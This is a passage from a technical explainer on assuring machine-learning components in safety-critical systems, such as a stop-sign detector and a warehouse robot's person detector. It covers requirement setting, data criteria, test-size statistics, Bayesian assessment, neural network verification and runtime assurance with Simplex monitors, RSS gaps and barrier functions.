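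To meet the robustness requirement, the component must reach this score across the expected range of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage and obstruction. In the guides' illustration, a trained model stays above 0.90 until artificial haze in the images reaches 0.5. To use such a result, engineers have to work out what visibility on a real road corresponds to a haze level of 0.5. If thicker fog is common, the developers can improve the model or ask the vehicle's designers to restrict driving in fog.

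A single score makes models easier to compare, but it combines errors that have different consequences. A model that misses more signs can keep the same mAP by making fewer false detections. The developers therefore have to show that every model scoring at least 0.90 also meets the original three requirements. They can attempt this through expert review or simulation.

The location requirement shows how difficult this is. Both guides tell developers to show that any box too inaccurate for the metric would also break the 1.2-metre limit. But safety depends on the reverse, that any position error over 1.2 metres fails the metric. Suppose the vehicle estimates distance from the size of the box, and the box around a sign 80 metres away is 10% too narrow and 10% too short. The intersection over union is 0.81, so the detection counts as correct under the 0.5 threshold that developers often use.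 But the estimated distance is 89 metres, an error of nearly nine metres. Developers therefore need a separate limit on position error.

### Detections per frame and per sign

The 95% figure relies on the vehicle seeing each sign in many frames, which is why it looks lenient for a safety requirement. If each frame has an independent 5% chance of a miss, the chance of missing the sign in ten frames in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

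But successive frames show the same sign behind the same branch, in the same light and through the same dirty lens. Suppose the component never detects 4% of signs, because they are faded or partly covered, and misses the others in 1% of frames. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, the component detects signs in just over 95% of frames and meets the requirement. The vehicle still misses four signs in 100, four times the number permitted in the invented figures above. A component with the same per-frame score could therefore miss almost no signs or several per 1,000 miles.

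The average over frames also gives too much weight to slow traffic. At ten frames a second, a vehicle that takes a minute to crawl the last 80 metres in a queue produces 600 frames, while one travelling at 50 km/h produces fewer than 60. The slow approach therefore counts about ten times as much in the score, although a late detection is more dangerous at speed.

A similar problem affects the limit on false detections. At ten frames a second, a 1% rate per frame means one false detection every ten seconds on average, so the vehicle must wait for several detections before it brakes. This filters out isolated errors but not repeated ones, which may occur when a red advertising board looks like a stop sign in every frame for several seconds.

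Developers can avoid these problems by writing the main requirement per sign. For example, the component might have to detect at least 99 of every 100 signs in enough frames before the vehicle reaches its stopping distance. Hawkins already starts from a permitted probability per sign and notes that designers can specify how many frames each sign needs. That information is lost when the final requirement averages over all frames. The per-frame score is still useful for training, as long as the tests keep all frames of a sign together and count missed signs.

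### The robot's detector requirement

The robot's manufacturer can use the same method, starting from its target of no more than one undetected dangerous approach per million hours. All the figures remain illustrative. If T is the permitted rate per hour, n the number of encounters per hour and s the share of encounters in which only the detector can prevent a dangerous approach, the highest permitted miss rate is

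q = T / (n × s)

Without a scanner, every encounter depends on the detector, so s is 1. At ten encounters an hour, q is 10⁻⁶ / 10 = 10⁻⁷, so the detector could miss only one encounter in ten million. This assumes every miss leads to a dangerous approach, which is pessimistic because the robot is often driving in another direction.

With the scanner, the requirement is much easier to meet. By the earlier estimate, the scanner and the robot's direction of travel handle all but one encounter in 1,000. For the remaining encounters, q is 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴, or one miss in 10,000.

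This result depends on giving the detector the whole allowance, although the target also covers broken parts. If the manufacturer reserves half the allowance for those, the limit falls to one miss in 20,000. The result also depends on there being ten encounters an hour and on the scanner continuing to perform as well as estimated. If a site stores more goods on the lowest shelves and workers lean out twice as often, the detector can miss only half as often.

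The limit of one in 10,000 also applies only to the remainder, which consists mostly of people leaning out of racks. A detector with that miss rate over all encounters could have all its misses in this group, which makes up one encounter in 1,000. It would then miss one in ten of the people who depend on it, and the robot would have an undetected dangerous approach every 1,000 hours, a thousand times the target rate. The scanner and the detector use different technology, but the same posture can cause both to miss a person, so the manufacturer cannot multiply their average miss rates to estimate how often both fail.

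The requirement for each image depends on how the errors are related. At full speed, the detector gets about three images of a person before the robot has to brake. If errors in the three images were independent, finding the person in 95.4% of images would be enough, because 0.046³ is about 10⁻⁴. If a person who is missed once is always missed three times, the detector needs 99.99%. The manufacturer therefore writes the requirement per encounter:

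1. When a person is in the robot's path but outside the scanner's plane, the detector must report them before the gap falls below 3.27 m in all but one encounter in 10,000.
2. The limit applies separately to people who are leaning, bending and kneeling, and in the dimmest permitted light, where the robot drives more slowly and the required distance is shorter.
3. The position error must stay within 0.1 m, the allowance in the separation formula. If the robot estimates distance from a person's height in the image, an error of 3% in that height uses up the whole allowance.
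4. The detector may cause at most one false stop an hour. At ten images a second, and if the robot brakes on a single detection, that is about one image in 36,000. Staff are likely to override a robot that stops much more often.

The developers may be unable to achieve a miss rate of one in 10,000, or to demonstrate it with a realistic number of tests. The manufacturer can then change the allocation. If an additional certified sensor at chest height left only one encounter in 100,000 to the detector, the detector could miss one in 100 of those and the robot would still meet its target.

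### Requirements for the data

Training data partly replace the detailed specification used in conventional software, so they need requirements of their own. AMLAS has four criteria for the data, and ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to trace each data requirement to a safety requirement. In the stop-sign example, the developers have about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 types of sign.

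**Relevance** means that the data resemble what the component will meet in use. The vehicle will drive in Britain, so the developers remove signs that British roads do not have. They accept images from a different camera because its performance is comparable and its resolution is identical. The German images still differ from British ones in some ways. For example, traffic drives on the right in Germany, so roadside signs usually appear on the other side of the image.

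**Accuracy** concerns the labels. Every box must contain the whole sign, even if a branch hides part of it. The developers train their labellers to follow this rule, and they check random samples of the labels.

**Balance** means having enough samples of each type of sign. The example requires equal numbers, so the developers discard some of the many speed-limit signs and merge several rare wildlife warnings into one type. Merging is harmless if the vehicle reacts to all of them the same way. But equal numbers do not reflect risk, because missing a stop sign is usually worse than missing a deer warning. Paterson and colleagues list how to justify data criteria from a safety perspective as an open question.

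**Completeness** means that the data cover the conditions in the robustness requirement. The example requires samples of every viable combination of its six features, which have three or four levels each. That makes 1,728 combinations for each of 43 types of sign, or about 74,000 in total. Some of these cannot occur, such as strong glare in thick fog, but the rest are still too many for 52,000 images to cover well. The developers find too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones, using generative AI for rain and glare, and check a random sample. These images fill the gap only as far as the artificial rain resembles real rain.

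The data requirements may also fail to cover some of the data the model learned from. To save time, the developers in the example start from a network already trained for an autonomous truck, which Hawkins justifies by the similarity of the driving scenes. But the images used in that earlier training also shaped the network, so the developers should check where those images came from and what they lacked.

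The robot will capture few of the most important images in ordinary operation. A fleet of 50 robots has about a million encounters a year, but only about 1,000 of them depend on the detector, and many of those may involve the same few workers. The developers therefore need to stage scenes of people leaning out of racks, with different clothing, lighting and loads, while keeping the robot at a safe distance or under manual control. They have to take the images with the robot's own camera at its usual height and include the longest exposures it will use. Labellers should mark the whole person even when a rack hides the legs. A separate team must collect the verification data, which should contain a larger share of difficult cases than the training data.

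### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators face the same problem under a stricter tradition of tracing each line of code to a requirement. EASA's answer is learning assurance, a set of planned steps for finding and correcting errors in how a model learns. The applicant first writes requirements for the learned component and describes its ODD. It must then prepare training, validation and test sets, with evidence that they are correct, complete and representative. After training the model and recording how it was chosen, the applicant must show that it performs well on new data and remains stable when its inputs vary. The applicant then converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verifies it again.

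The second verification is necessary because conversion can change the model. In the stop-sign example, the vehicle's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights with less precision, so the developers have to repeat their tests on that computer even though they have not retrained the network.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a more detailed technical method, and their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) outlines the draft. The method treats the models and the data processing around them as one unit, called the machine learning constituent. Engineers set this unit's requirements for performance and data quality at the level of the aircraft system, and they need more evidence when a failure would have a more serious effect.

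SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Paterson and colleagues hold that assuring safety differs from making claims about performance, because safety depends on the system and its surroundings. In practice the two positions are closer than they sound, because a threshold can represent safety if engineers derive it from a hazard, and the aviation method still requires a hazard assessment of the aircraft's functions. But the stop-sign example shows that engineers can derive a threshold from a proper analysis and still measure the wrong thing.

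The first edition covers only supervised models that stop learning before release, and only up to development assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels. Levels A and B are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, so an aircraft maker that wants to use a learned component in such a function has to design the system so that other equipment meets most of the safety requirement, as the scanner does for the warehouse robot.

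## Testing the component and working out what the results support

The warehouse robot's person detector may miss at most one in 10,000 of the people who depend on it, meaning those in the robot's path whom the scanner cannot detect. To test this, the manufacturer stages encounters with such people and counts the misses. If the detector's true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The manufacturer wants a detector whose miss rate is at the limit to pass no more than 5% of the time, so it sets (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solves for n:

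n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, n is about 3/p. If the test plan allows one miss, the equation also includes the probability of exactly one miss, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which increases n. The table gives rounded results.

| Highest permitted miss rate | Encounters if no miss is allowed | If one is allowed | If two are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
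| 1 in 10,000 (with the scanner) | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 10 million (without the scanner) | 30 million | 47 million | 63 million |

The 30,000 encounters must all be of the kind the scanner misses. The site's 50 robots have 30,000 ordinary encounters in about eleven days, but only about 30 of those depend on the detector. Thirty encounters without a miss show only that the detector misses fewer than about one in ten. At this rate, the fleet would take 30 years to have 30,000 encounters that depend on the detector.

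Staging 30,000 encounters at one every two minutes takes 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour days. The separate limits for leaning, bending and kneeling triple the work, and testing in dim light would add more. The extra certified sensor at chest height therefore looks much more attractive. It would relax the detector's limit to one miss in 100, and the manufacturer could test each posture with 300 encounters in ten hours, provided that they were encounters both other sensors miss.

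A detector can meet the limit and still fail the test. If its true miss rate is one in 30,000, a third of the limit, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss. A detector with a tenth of the permitted miss rate has a 74% chance of passing, or 92% if the plan allows one miss in 47,000 encounters. But the manufacturer has to choose the plan before testing. If it starts with 30,000 encounters, sees one miss and only then extends the test to 47,000, a detector exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

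### Where proof by testing runs out

The same arithmetic applies to failures per hour. The European Commission's indicative value for driverless vehicles is one death per ten million hours, so a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles meet that value. A thousand vehicles driving day and night would take nearly three and a half years to accumulate those hours, and their software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

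Kalra and Paddock did this calculation per mile in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. A company would need 275 million miles without a death to show that an automated vehicle kills no more often than American drivers did in 2013. Showing a 20% improvement would take about five billion miles, during which some deaths would be expected. They concluded that the test fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive these distances, so test driving alone could not justify release. Larger fleets can now cover such distances, but they do so in service, after the decision to release them.

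Aviation engineers faced this problem earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, so 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. They also examined whether engineers could test a program, fix each bug and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend reached the target after 23 bugs, but finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Testing faster than real time helps only with slow systems, not with a flight computer that handles ten or more inputs a second.

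Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise argued that some requirements are beyond what anyone can demonstrate. The robot's target of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour falls in Butler and Finelli's moderate range, since they use "ultrareliability" for rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Testing the target directly is still infeasible because it would take three million robot hours.

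The manufacturer makes the problem manageable by dividing the target between the scanner and the detector. Butler and Finelli distrust such divisions when they depend on the two parts failing independently, because no feasible experiment can confirm independence at very low failure rates. The staged encounters avoid this assumption because they test the detector only on people the scanner has already missed. The manufacturer must still check how often the scanner misses someone. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability of about 10⁻ʳ to within 10% takes roughly 10ʳ⁺² random samples. For a miss rate of one in 1,000, that means 100,000 encounters, or about five weeks of the fleet's normal work, with overhead cameras recording the people the scanner misses.

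### Adding evidence from before the test

The formula leaves out everything the manufacturer knew before testing. Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses earlier evidence about the failure rate, and update it with the test results. They give the probability that the failure rate is below the limit. Many readers wrongly think the 95% in the earlier formula means this. The weakness of Bayesian methods is that the choice of prior largely determines the answer when a test produces few or no failures.

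Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for much less than a full distribution. The assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε, plus a floor below which no real machine could go. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, then searches all priors that fit these statements for the one that gives the least favourable result. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the rate is at most p comes out as at least

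θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the driving example, the goal is a vehicle 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the vehicle meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to conclude that it is at least as safe as human drivers, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is 10% confident needs 476 million. For the robot's detector, with a goal of one miss in a million, the corresponding numbers are about 7,500 and 52,000 encounters.

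The saving in miles depends on justifying the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from simple, conventional safety channels that engineers can verify thoroughly. That argument is hard to make for a neural network whose developers expect it to have errors. The method also becomes much more demanding once failures occur. With 43 deaths, it requires about 79 billion miles to support a claim for which the RAND method requires five billion.

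Evidence from one place only partly applies to another. Suppose the vehicle has driven its 69 million miles in one city and the company wants to make the same claim in a second. If the assessor is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous for the vehicle, another 19 million miles are enough. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the vehicle needs 170 million miles, more than it needed in the first city, because the strong prior applied only there.

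*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that poor records can make a cautious assessment method give optimistic results. The paper considers a monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. If the log records only that the monitor failed, a modest amount of further operation may appear to restore confidence. When the analysis separates the two errors and assumes very little in advance, no amount of failure-free operation restores 95% confidence after a single failure. The robot's logs should therefore distinguish failures to detect a person from unnecessary stops.

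If an assessment allows for some doubt about whether the trials are independent, confidence can rise with failure-free operation at first but eventually fall. A very long run without failures starts to suggest that conditions have been persistently easy, as they would be for a robot that spends months in the best-lit aisles.

### Choosing the cases

Developers can also run fewer trials by looking for difficult situations instead of waiting for them to occur. In scenario-based testing, they divide the operational design domain (ODD) into types of situation and test selected examples of each. To get an overall failure rate, they must weight the results for each type by its share of operation, as in the manufacturer's estimate of undetected dangerous approaches.

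Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, object that developers often report only how much of their scenario list they have covered, and leave out each scenario's share of real driving. Full coverage does not show how much risk remains or when to stop testing. Finding more faults may not make a vehicle much safer either, because some faults rarely cause failures. In an IBM software study they cite, over 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years. Random driving finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, but in their analysis neither it nor scenario-based testing is always better.

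*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe on 14 driving skills in a simulation of the University of Michigan's test track. Each skill had between 33 and 99 cases, with dangerous ones overrepresented, and the researchers ran each case three times. Any collision meant failure. The software passed six skills. It hit something in 79% of the cases in which a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, but in fewer than 3% of unprotected left turns.

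Such a test is good at exposing poor software, but passing it is weaker evidence that software is safe. The software had no collisions in 50 crosswalk cases, but even if those had been a random sample of real crossings, the result would be compatible with a collision in one of every 17 crossings.

### Simulating rare events

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in a simulation and then weights the results to correct for the change. Suppose people lean out of racks in one encounter in 1,000, and the component misses only those people. The simulator can make somebody lean out in half of the encounters and count each miss as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002 of a miss. If 10,000 encounters produce ten misses, the estimated rate in normal operation is 10 × 0.002 / 10,000, or two misses per million encounters. Ordinary simulation would need about five million encounters to produce ten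 misses.

The correction relies on knowing how often people really lean out. If they do so twice as often as assumed, the true rate is twice the estimate. The method also cannot count failures that the simulator never produces, such as failures to detect crawling workers when no simulated worker crawls.

Liu and colleagues used this method for whole journeys, with simulated drivers who challenged the vehicle more often than real ones do. From about 3,500 laps, they estimated that Autoware.Universe crashes once every 330 miles, compared with once every 330,000 miles for human drivers. The laps also exposed faults that no fixed scenario had covered, including one that left the vehicle stuck in a roundabout, which the developers then fixed. But ordinary simulation would also have found plenty of crashes at that rate, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work for a vehicle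 nearly as safe as people.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in on a motorway, with errors added to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Two guided search methods found failures where random simulation found none. These failures help engineers repair the system, but they don't show how often it fails. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that searches for individual failures usually cover only part of the failure space, and proposes a way to estimate the failure probability with an error guarantee for a limited number of samples.

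### Checking the simulator

All of these estimates are about the simulated world. Liu and colleagues checked their simulation by comparing its human drivers with accident records from Michigan. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles and the real ones 3.00 times, with a similar mix of crash types. This is good evidence that the simulation reproduces how people crash into each other, but weaker evidence that it reproduces how they would react to an automated vehicle that brakes where no human would.

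The researchers also bypassed the software's perception and gave it the exact positions of everything around it, so their crash rate excludes any crash caused by failing to detect someone. A simulation of the warehouse robot with the same shortcut would leave out the failure the manufacturer is trying to measure. Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that nobody yet had a rigorous way to translate a simulator's fidelity into a statement about risk.

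Engineers can repeat some simulated trials in reality and measure the difference. If the detector misses 2% of people in simulation and 5% in the same encounters staged in reality, they add three percentage points to the result of a much larger simulated test, plus a margin for uncertainty in the correction. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) seeks confidence intervals for these corrected results that hold for any number of real trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, reports that pairing trials in this way saves up to a quarter of the real trials when simulated and real results agree closely, and none when they are unrelated.

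Even that saving may be unavailable for the robot's detector. If its true miss rate is near one in 10,000, a few hundred paired encounters will probably include no real misses, so they cannot show whether the simulator understates that rate by a factor of ten.

### Proving properties of a neural network

Testing checks individual inputs, whereas formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a range. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Developers trained small neural networks for it to replace a very large table of manoeuvre advice. In 2017, a Stanford-led team proved several properties of these networks. One was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Each network has about 13,000 parameters (the numbers set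 by training) and only five inputs, which describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft.

Most verification tools calculate lower and upper bounds on the value of each part of the network over the whole input range. Suppose a tiny network adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x), where x lies between −1 and 1. Each part can reach 1, so the tool calculates an upper bound of 2 for the sum. The true maximum is 1, because the two parts are never positive at the same time. Splitting the range at zero and calculating bounds for each half separately gives the correct maximum, but large networks can require an enormous number of splits.

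Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 13 tools. The 2026 problems still included ACAS Xu. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, whose problem set dates from 2022. The winning tool settled 3,164 problems in the main part of the competition, 1,982 with a proof and the rest with a counterexample.

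The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One problem set could include vision transformers, a common modern type of image network, only after they were shrunk to two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters. The type of property also matters. For VGG-16, a property may allow changes to a single pixel or to all 150,528 input values.

For images, the usual property to prove is that the answer stays correct when every colour value changes by up to a small amount. Networks trained to make such proofs easier lose accuracy. One classified 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, but the best tool could prove that the answer would stay correct for only 66.0% of the photographs when each value could change by up to 2/255, less than 1% of its range. For a network trained to tolerate changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. About 5% of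 60,000 such proof tasks remained unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

A proof of this kind covers only slightly altered copies of particular images. It does not cover new photographs, or changes such as a worker kneeling instead of standing or wearing a new jacket, which alter thousands of pixels by large amounts. A manufacturer could prove that the detector withstands camera noise on every image in its test set and still not know how it performs on postures that are missing from the set.

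One problem set in the competition gets closer to properties that matter by placing an image generator in front of the network under test. The inputs to the combined system are a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, so a proof can cover all generated pictures of a vehicle within a range of distances. The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so its relevance to real scenes depends on how realistic those pictures are. Proofs remain most useful for small networks with physical inputs, such as one that chooses a robot's speed from measured distances.

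The tools can also produce faulty results. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding can also cause errors, because a proof usually assumes exact arithmetic while the robot's computer rounds at every step.

### Putting a margin on each prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a margin for its next prediction, without assuming anything about how the model works. Suppose the detector estimates the distance to each person, and the manufacturer measures the true distance in 99 new encounters and finds that the 90th smallest error is 0.14 m. If the next encounter is of the same kind, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, so the robot can treat each estimate as accurate to within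 0.14 m with that probability. Christensen and colleagues used the same counting argument to set the boundary of their operating region.

In this example, the separation formula's 0.1 m allowance for position errors is too small. The manufacturer can improve the detector or increase the allowance. Covering rarer errors requires more data. A 99% margin requires at least 99 encounters, and a 99.99% margin requires at least 9,999.

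The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old and new encounters are equally likely to occur in any order. If the manufacturer measured the errors in summer and the robot works through a dark winter, a new error is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. The assumption also fails if the measured errors come from ninety-nine consecutive images of one worker.

The 90% is also an average over all encounters. If 5% of encounters involve kneeling people, the margin could be wrong for every one of them and the guarantee would still hold. The manufacturer can calculate a separate margin for each posture, but the robot then has to recognise the posture first. Neither approach helps when the detector misses a person, because the robot then has no estimate to add a margin to.

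### What a few robot trials can show

The same statistics apply to learned robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images, and often written instructions, into movements. Researchers usually test them on real robots only a few dozen times. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses language models to help generate such policies, reports ten independent attempts at each task and the uncertainty in the success rate. Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate of 72% to 100%, and seven out of ten with a rate of 40% to 89%.

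*Physical AI* (2026) calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials show, with 95% confidence, only that a policy succeeds at least 83.2% of the time, so it could still fail about one time in six. Researchers need about 356 trials of each policy to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* repeats an earlier warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

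Recent methods reduce the number of trials needed to compare two policies. Sequential tests let researchers check the results as they arrive and stop once the difference is clear. These tests account for the repeated checks in advance, which the manufacturer did not do when it extended its test after an unwelcome miss. Researchers can also score how far the robot got instead of recording only success or failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that one difference took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish, but only 18 trials with graded scores. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines both ideas and reports up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests.

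These savings help a developer choose the better of two policies, but the better one may still be unsafe. For a graded score, the robot's manufacturer could record how far away each person is when the detector first reports them. A typical distance of 5 m would leave more margin than one of 3.3 m. But to derive a miss rate of one in 10,000 from a few hundred distances, the manufacturer would have to guess how distances are distributed far outside the range it has observed. That guess may not hold for a person the detector never reports because a pallet hides most of their body.

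### How a valid bound becomes invalid

Suppose the manufacturer hires 30 volunteers and stages 1,000 encounters with each, all without a miss. The total is 30,000, but the encounters are not independent, because a detector that finds a person once will usually find the same person again. With m encounters per person and a correlation of ρ between them, a standard correction from survey statistics reduces n encounters to roughly

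n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces the 30,000 encounters to the equivalent of about 590 independent ones, which support a limit of one miss in 200 instead of one in 10,000. If 3,000 volunteers had ten encounters each, the same total would be equivalent to about 20,700 independent encounters. The manufacturer should therefore spend its budget on more people, clothes and locations before paying for more repetitions. *Physical AI* gives similar warnings about robot trials that share an operator or a set-up.

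Reusing a test causes a different error. If the developers retrain the detector on the images it missed and rerun the same encounters, a perfect score shows mainly that the detector has learned those images. Choosing among several versions has a similar effect, even without retraining. Suppose 20 versions of the detector all have a miss rate exactly at the limit, and each takes its own test of 30,000 encounters. The chance that at least one passes is 64%, and the developers would release that one. To keep the overall chance at 5%, they would need about 60,000 encounters per version. It takes fewer encounters to choose a version on development data and give only that one the final test, with new encounters for each later release.

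Conditions can change after the test. Suppose the detector misses one person in 10,000, and the company then issues a new winter jacket. If 2% of the people it needs to detect wear the jacket, and it misses one in 20 of them, the overall miss rate rises to about 11 in 10,000. More tests with the old clothing would have reduced the statistical uncertainty but would not have revealed this problem. Salako and Muhammad therefore limit their results to periods between significant software updates or changes in the surroundings, so someone has to notice during operation when such a period has ended.

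## Monitoring the limits during operation and falling back safely

Test results for the robot's person detector apply only in conditions like those tested. The robot therefore needs a runtime monitor to check during operation whether it is still within its limits, and a fallback to bring it to a lower-risk state when it is not. Engineers call this combination runtime assurance.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

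The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the late 1990s. A capable but unproven controller runs the machine most of the time. A monitor compares the machine's state with its limits, and when the machine is about to cross one, a switch hands control to a simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly.

The unproven controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS used only the aircraft's predicted path and a terrain map. Because it needed no information about the pilot, engineers can replace the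 pilot with a neural network, and retrain it later, without verifying the monitor again.

The aviation standard for this architecture is ASTM F3269, whose current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Its drafters had unmanned aircraft in mind, but it may also apply to crewed aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the draft of that edition in *ASTM F3269*. The draft requires the monitor, switch and recovery function to have the same assurance level that the complex function would otherwise need. At every point where the complex function operates, there must also be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must add it or forbid the complex function from operating there.

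*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because completely verifying realistic learned systems is still infeasible. But Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance still requires some confidence in the main controller. A poor controller would trigger the fallback constantly, and the fallback could fail each time it activates.

### When to switch

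A machine can be within its limits and already beyond rescue. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine within the limits from then on. The monitor has to switch while the state is still recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues give a procedure that the monitor repeats at every time step:

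1. Read the machine's current state and the command that the main controller proposes.
2. Predict the state one time step later if the machine carries out that command.
3. Simulate the fallback, such as full braking, from the predicted state.
4. Allow the command if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a state where the machine can safely remain. Otherwise, start the fallback now.

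Every command that passes this check leaves the fallback available at the next step, so the machine always stays in a state from which it can recover.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives towards a stack of pallets at 1.5 m/s and its monitor runs ten times a second. With braking of 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 0.75 m to stop. At 0.80 m from the stack it can still stop, but another step at full speed would leave only 0.65 m, so the monitor must brake now. A monitor that checked only the current position would allow that step, and the robot would then hit the stack at about 0.55 m/s even under full braking. A delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes act would add 0.30 m to the stopping distance. For people, the separation formula also adds the distance they walk.

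The calculation depends on knowing what the fallback can do. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking and the monitor still starts the fallback at 0.80 m, the robot hits the stack at about 1 m/s. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that switching rules calculated in advance are only as accurate as the description of the recoverable states, and that a restrictive description makes them overcautious. Simulating the fallback during operation adapts better to changing surroundings, but the prediction becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

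Designers also need a rule for switching back, because control could otherwise alternate rapidly between the two controllers. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground. Other systems wait for a person to reset them.

### Safe distances between vehicles

For driverless cars, the best-known limits on distance come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. When one car follows another, the smallest safe gap is

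d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to a_acc until it reacts and then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_max.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, and the three rates are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². The safe gap is then about 40 m. If the developer instead assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the calculated gap shrinks to 32 m. IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that models like RSS have to include, but leaves the values to developers and regulators.

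A car that keeps the gap required by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) will not run into the car ahead, provided that both cars behave as assumed and the measured distances and speeds are correct. If another driver cuts in too closely, the automated car must brake until it has restored the gap. It may still crash, but the other driver is then responsible under RSS. The rule therefore limits only the crashes that the automated car causes.

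### Barrier functions

A robot that brakes fully whenever it reaches a boundary stops abruptly, which is unpleasant for passengers and wears out parts. Control barrier functions let it slow down gradually. Engineers choose a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its boundary. A filter then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. Well inside the region h may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all. From the permitted commands, the filter chooses the one closest to what the main controller proposed.

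For the robot approaching the pallets, the safe region contains the states from which it can still stop. Engineers can therefore use h = 2ad − v², where d is the distance to the stack, v the speed and a the braking rate of 1.5 m/s². With γ = 1 per second, a robot at 1.5 m/s has these limits:

| Distance to the stack | What the filter allows |
|---|---|
| 3 m | Acceleration of up to 0.75 m/s² |
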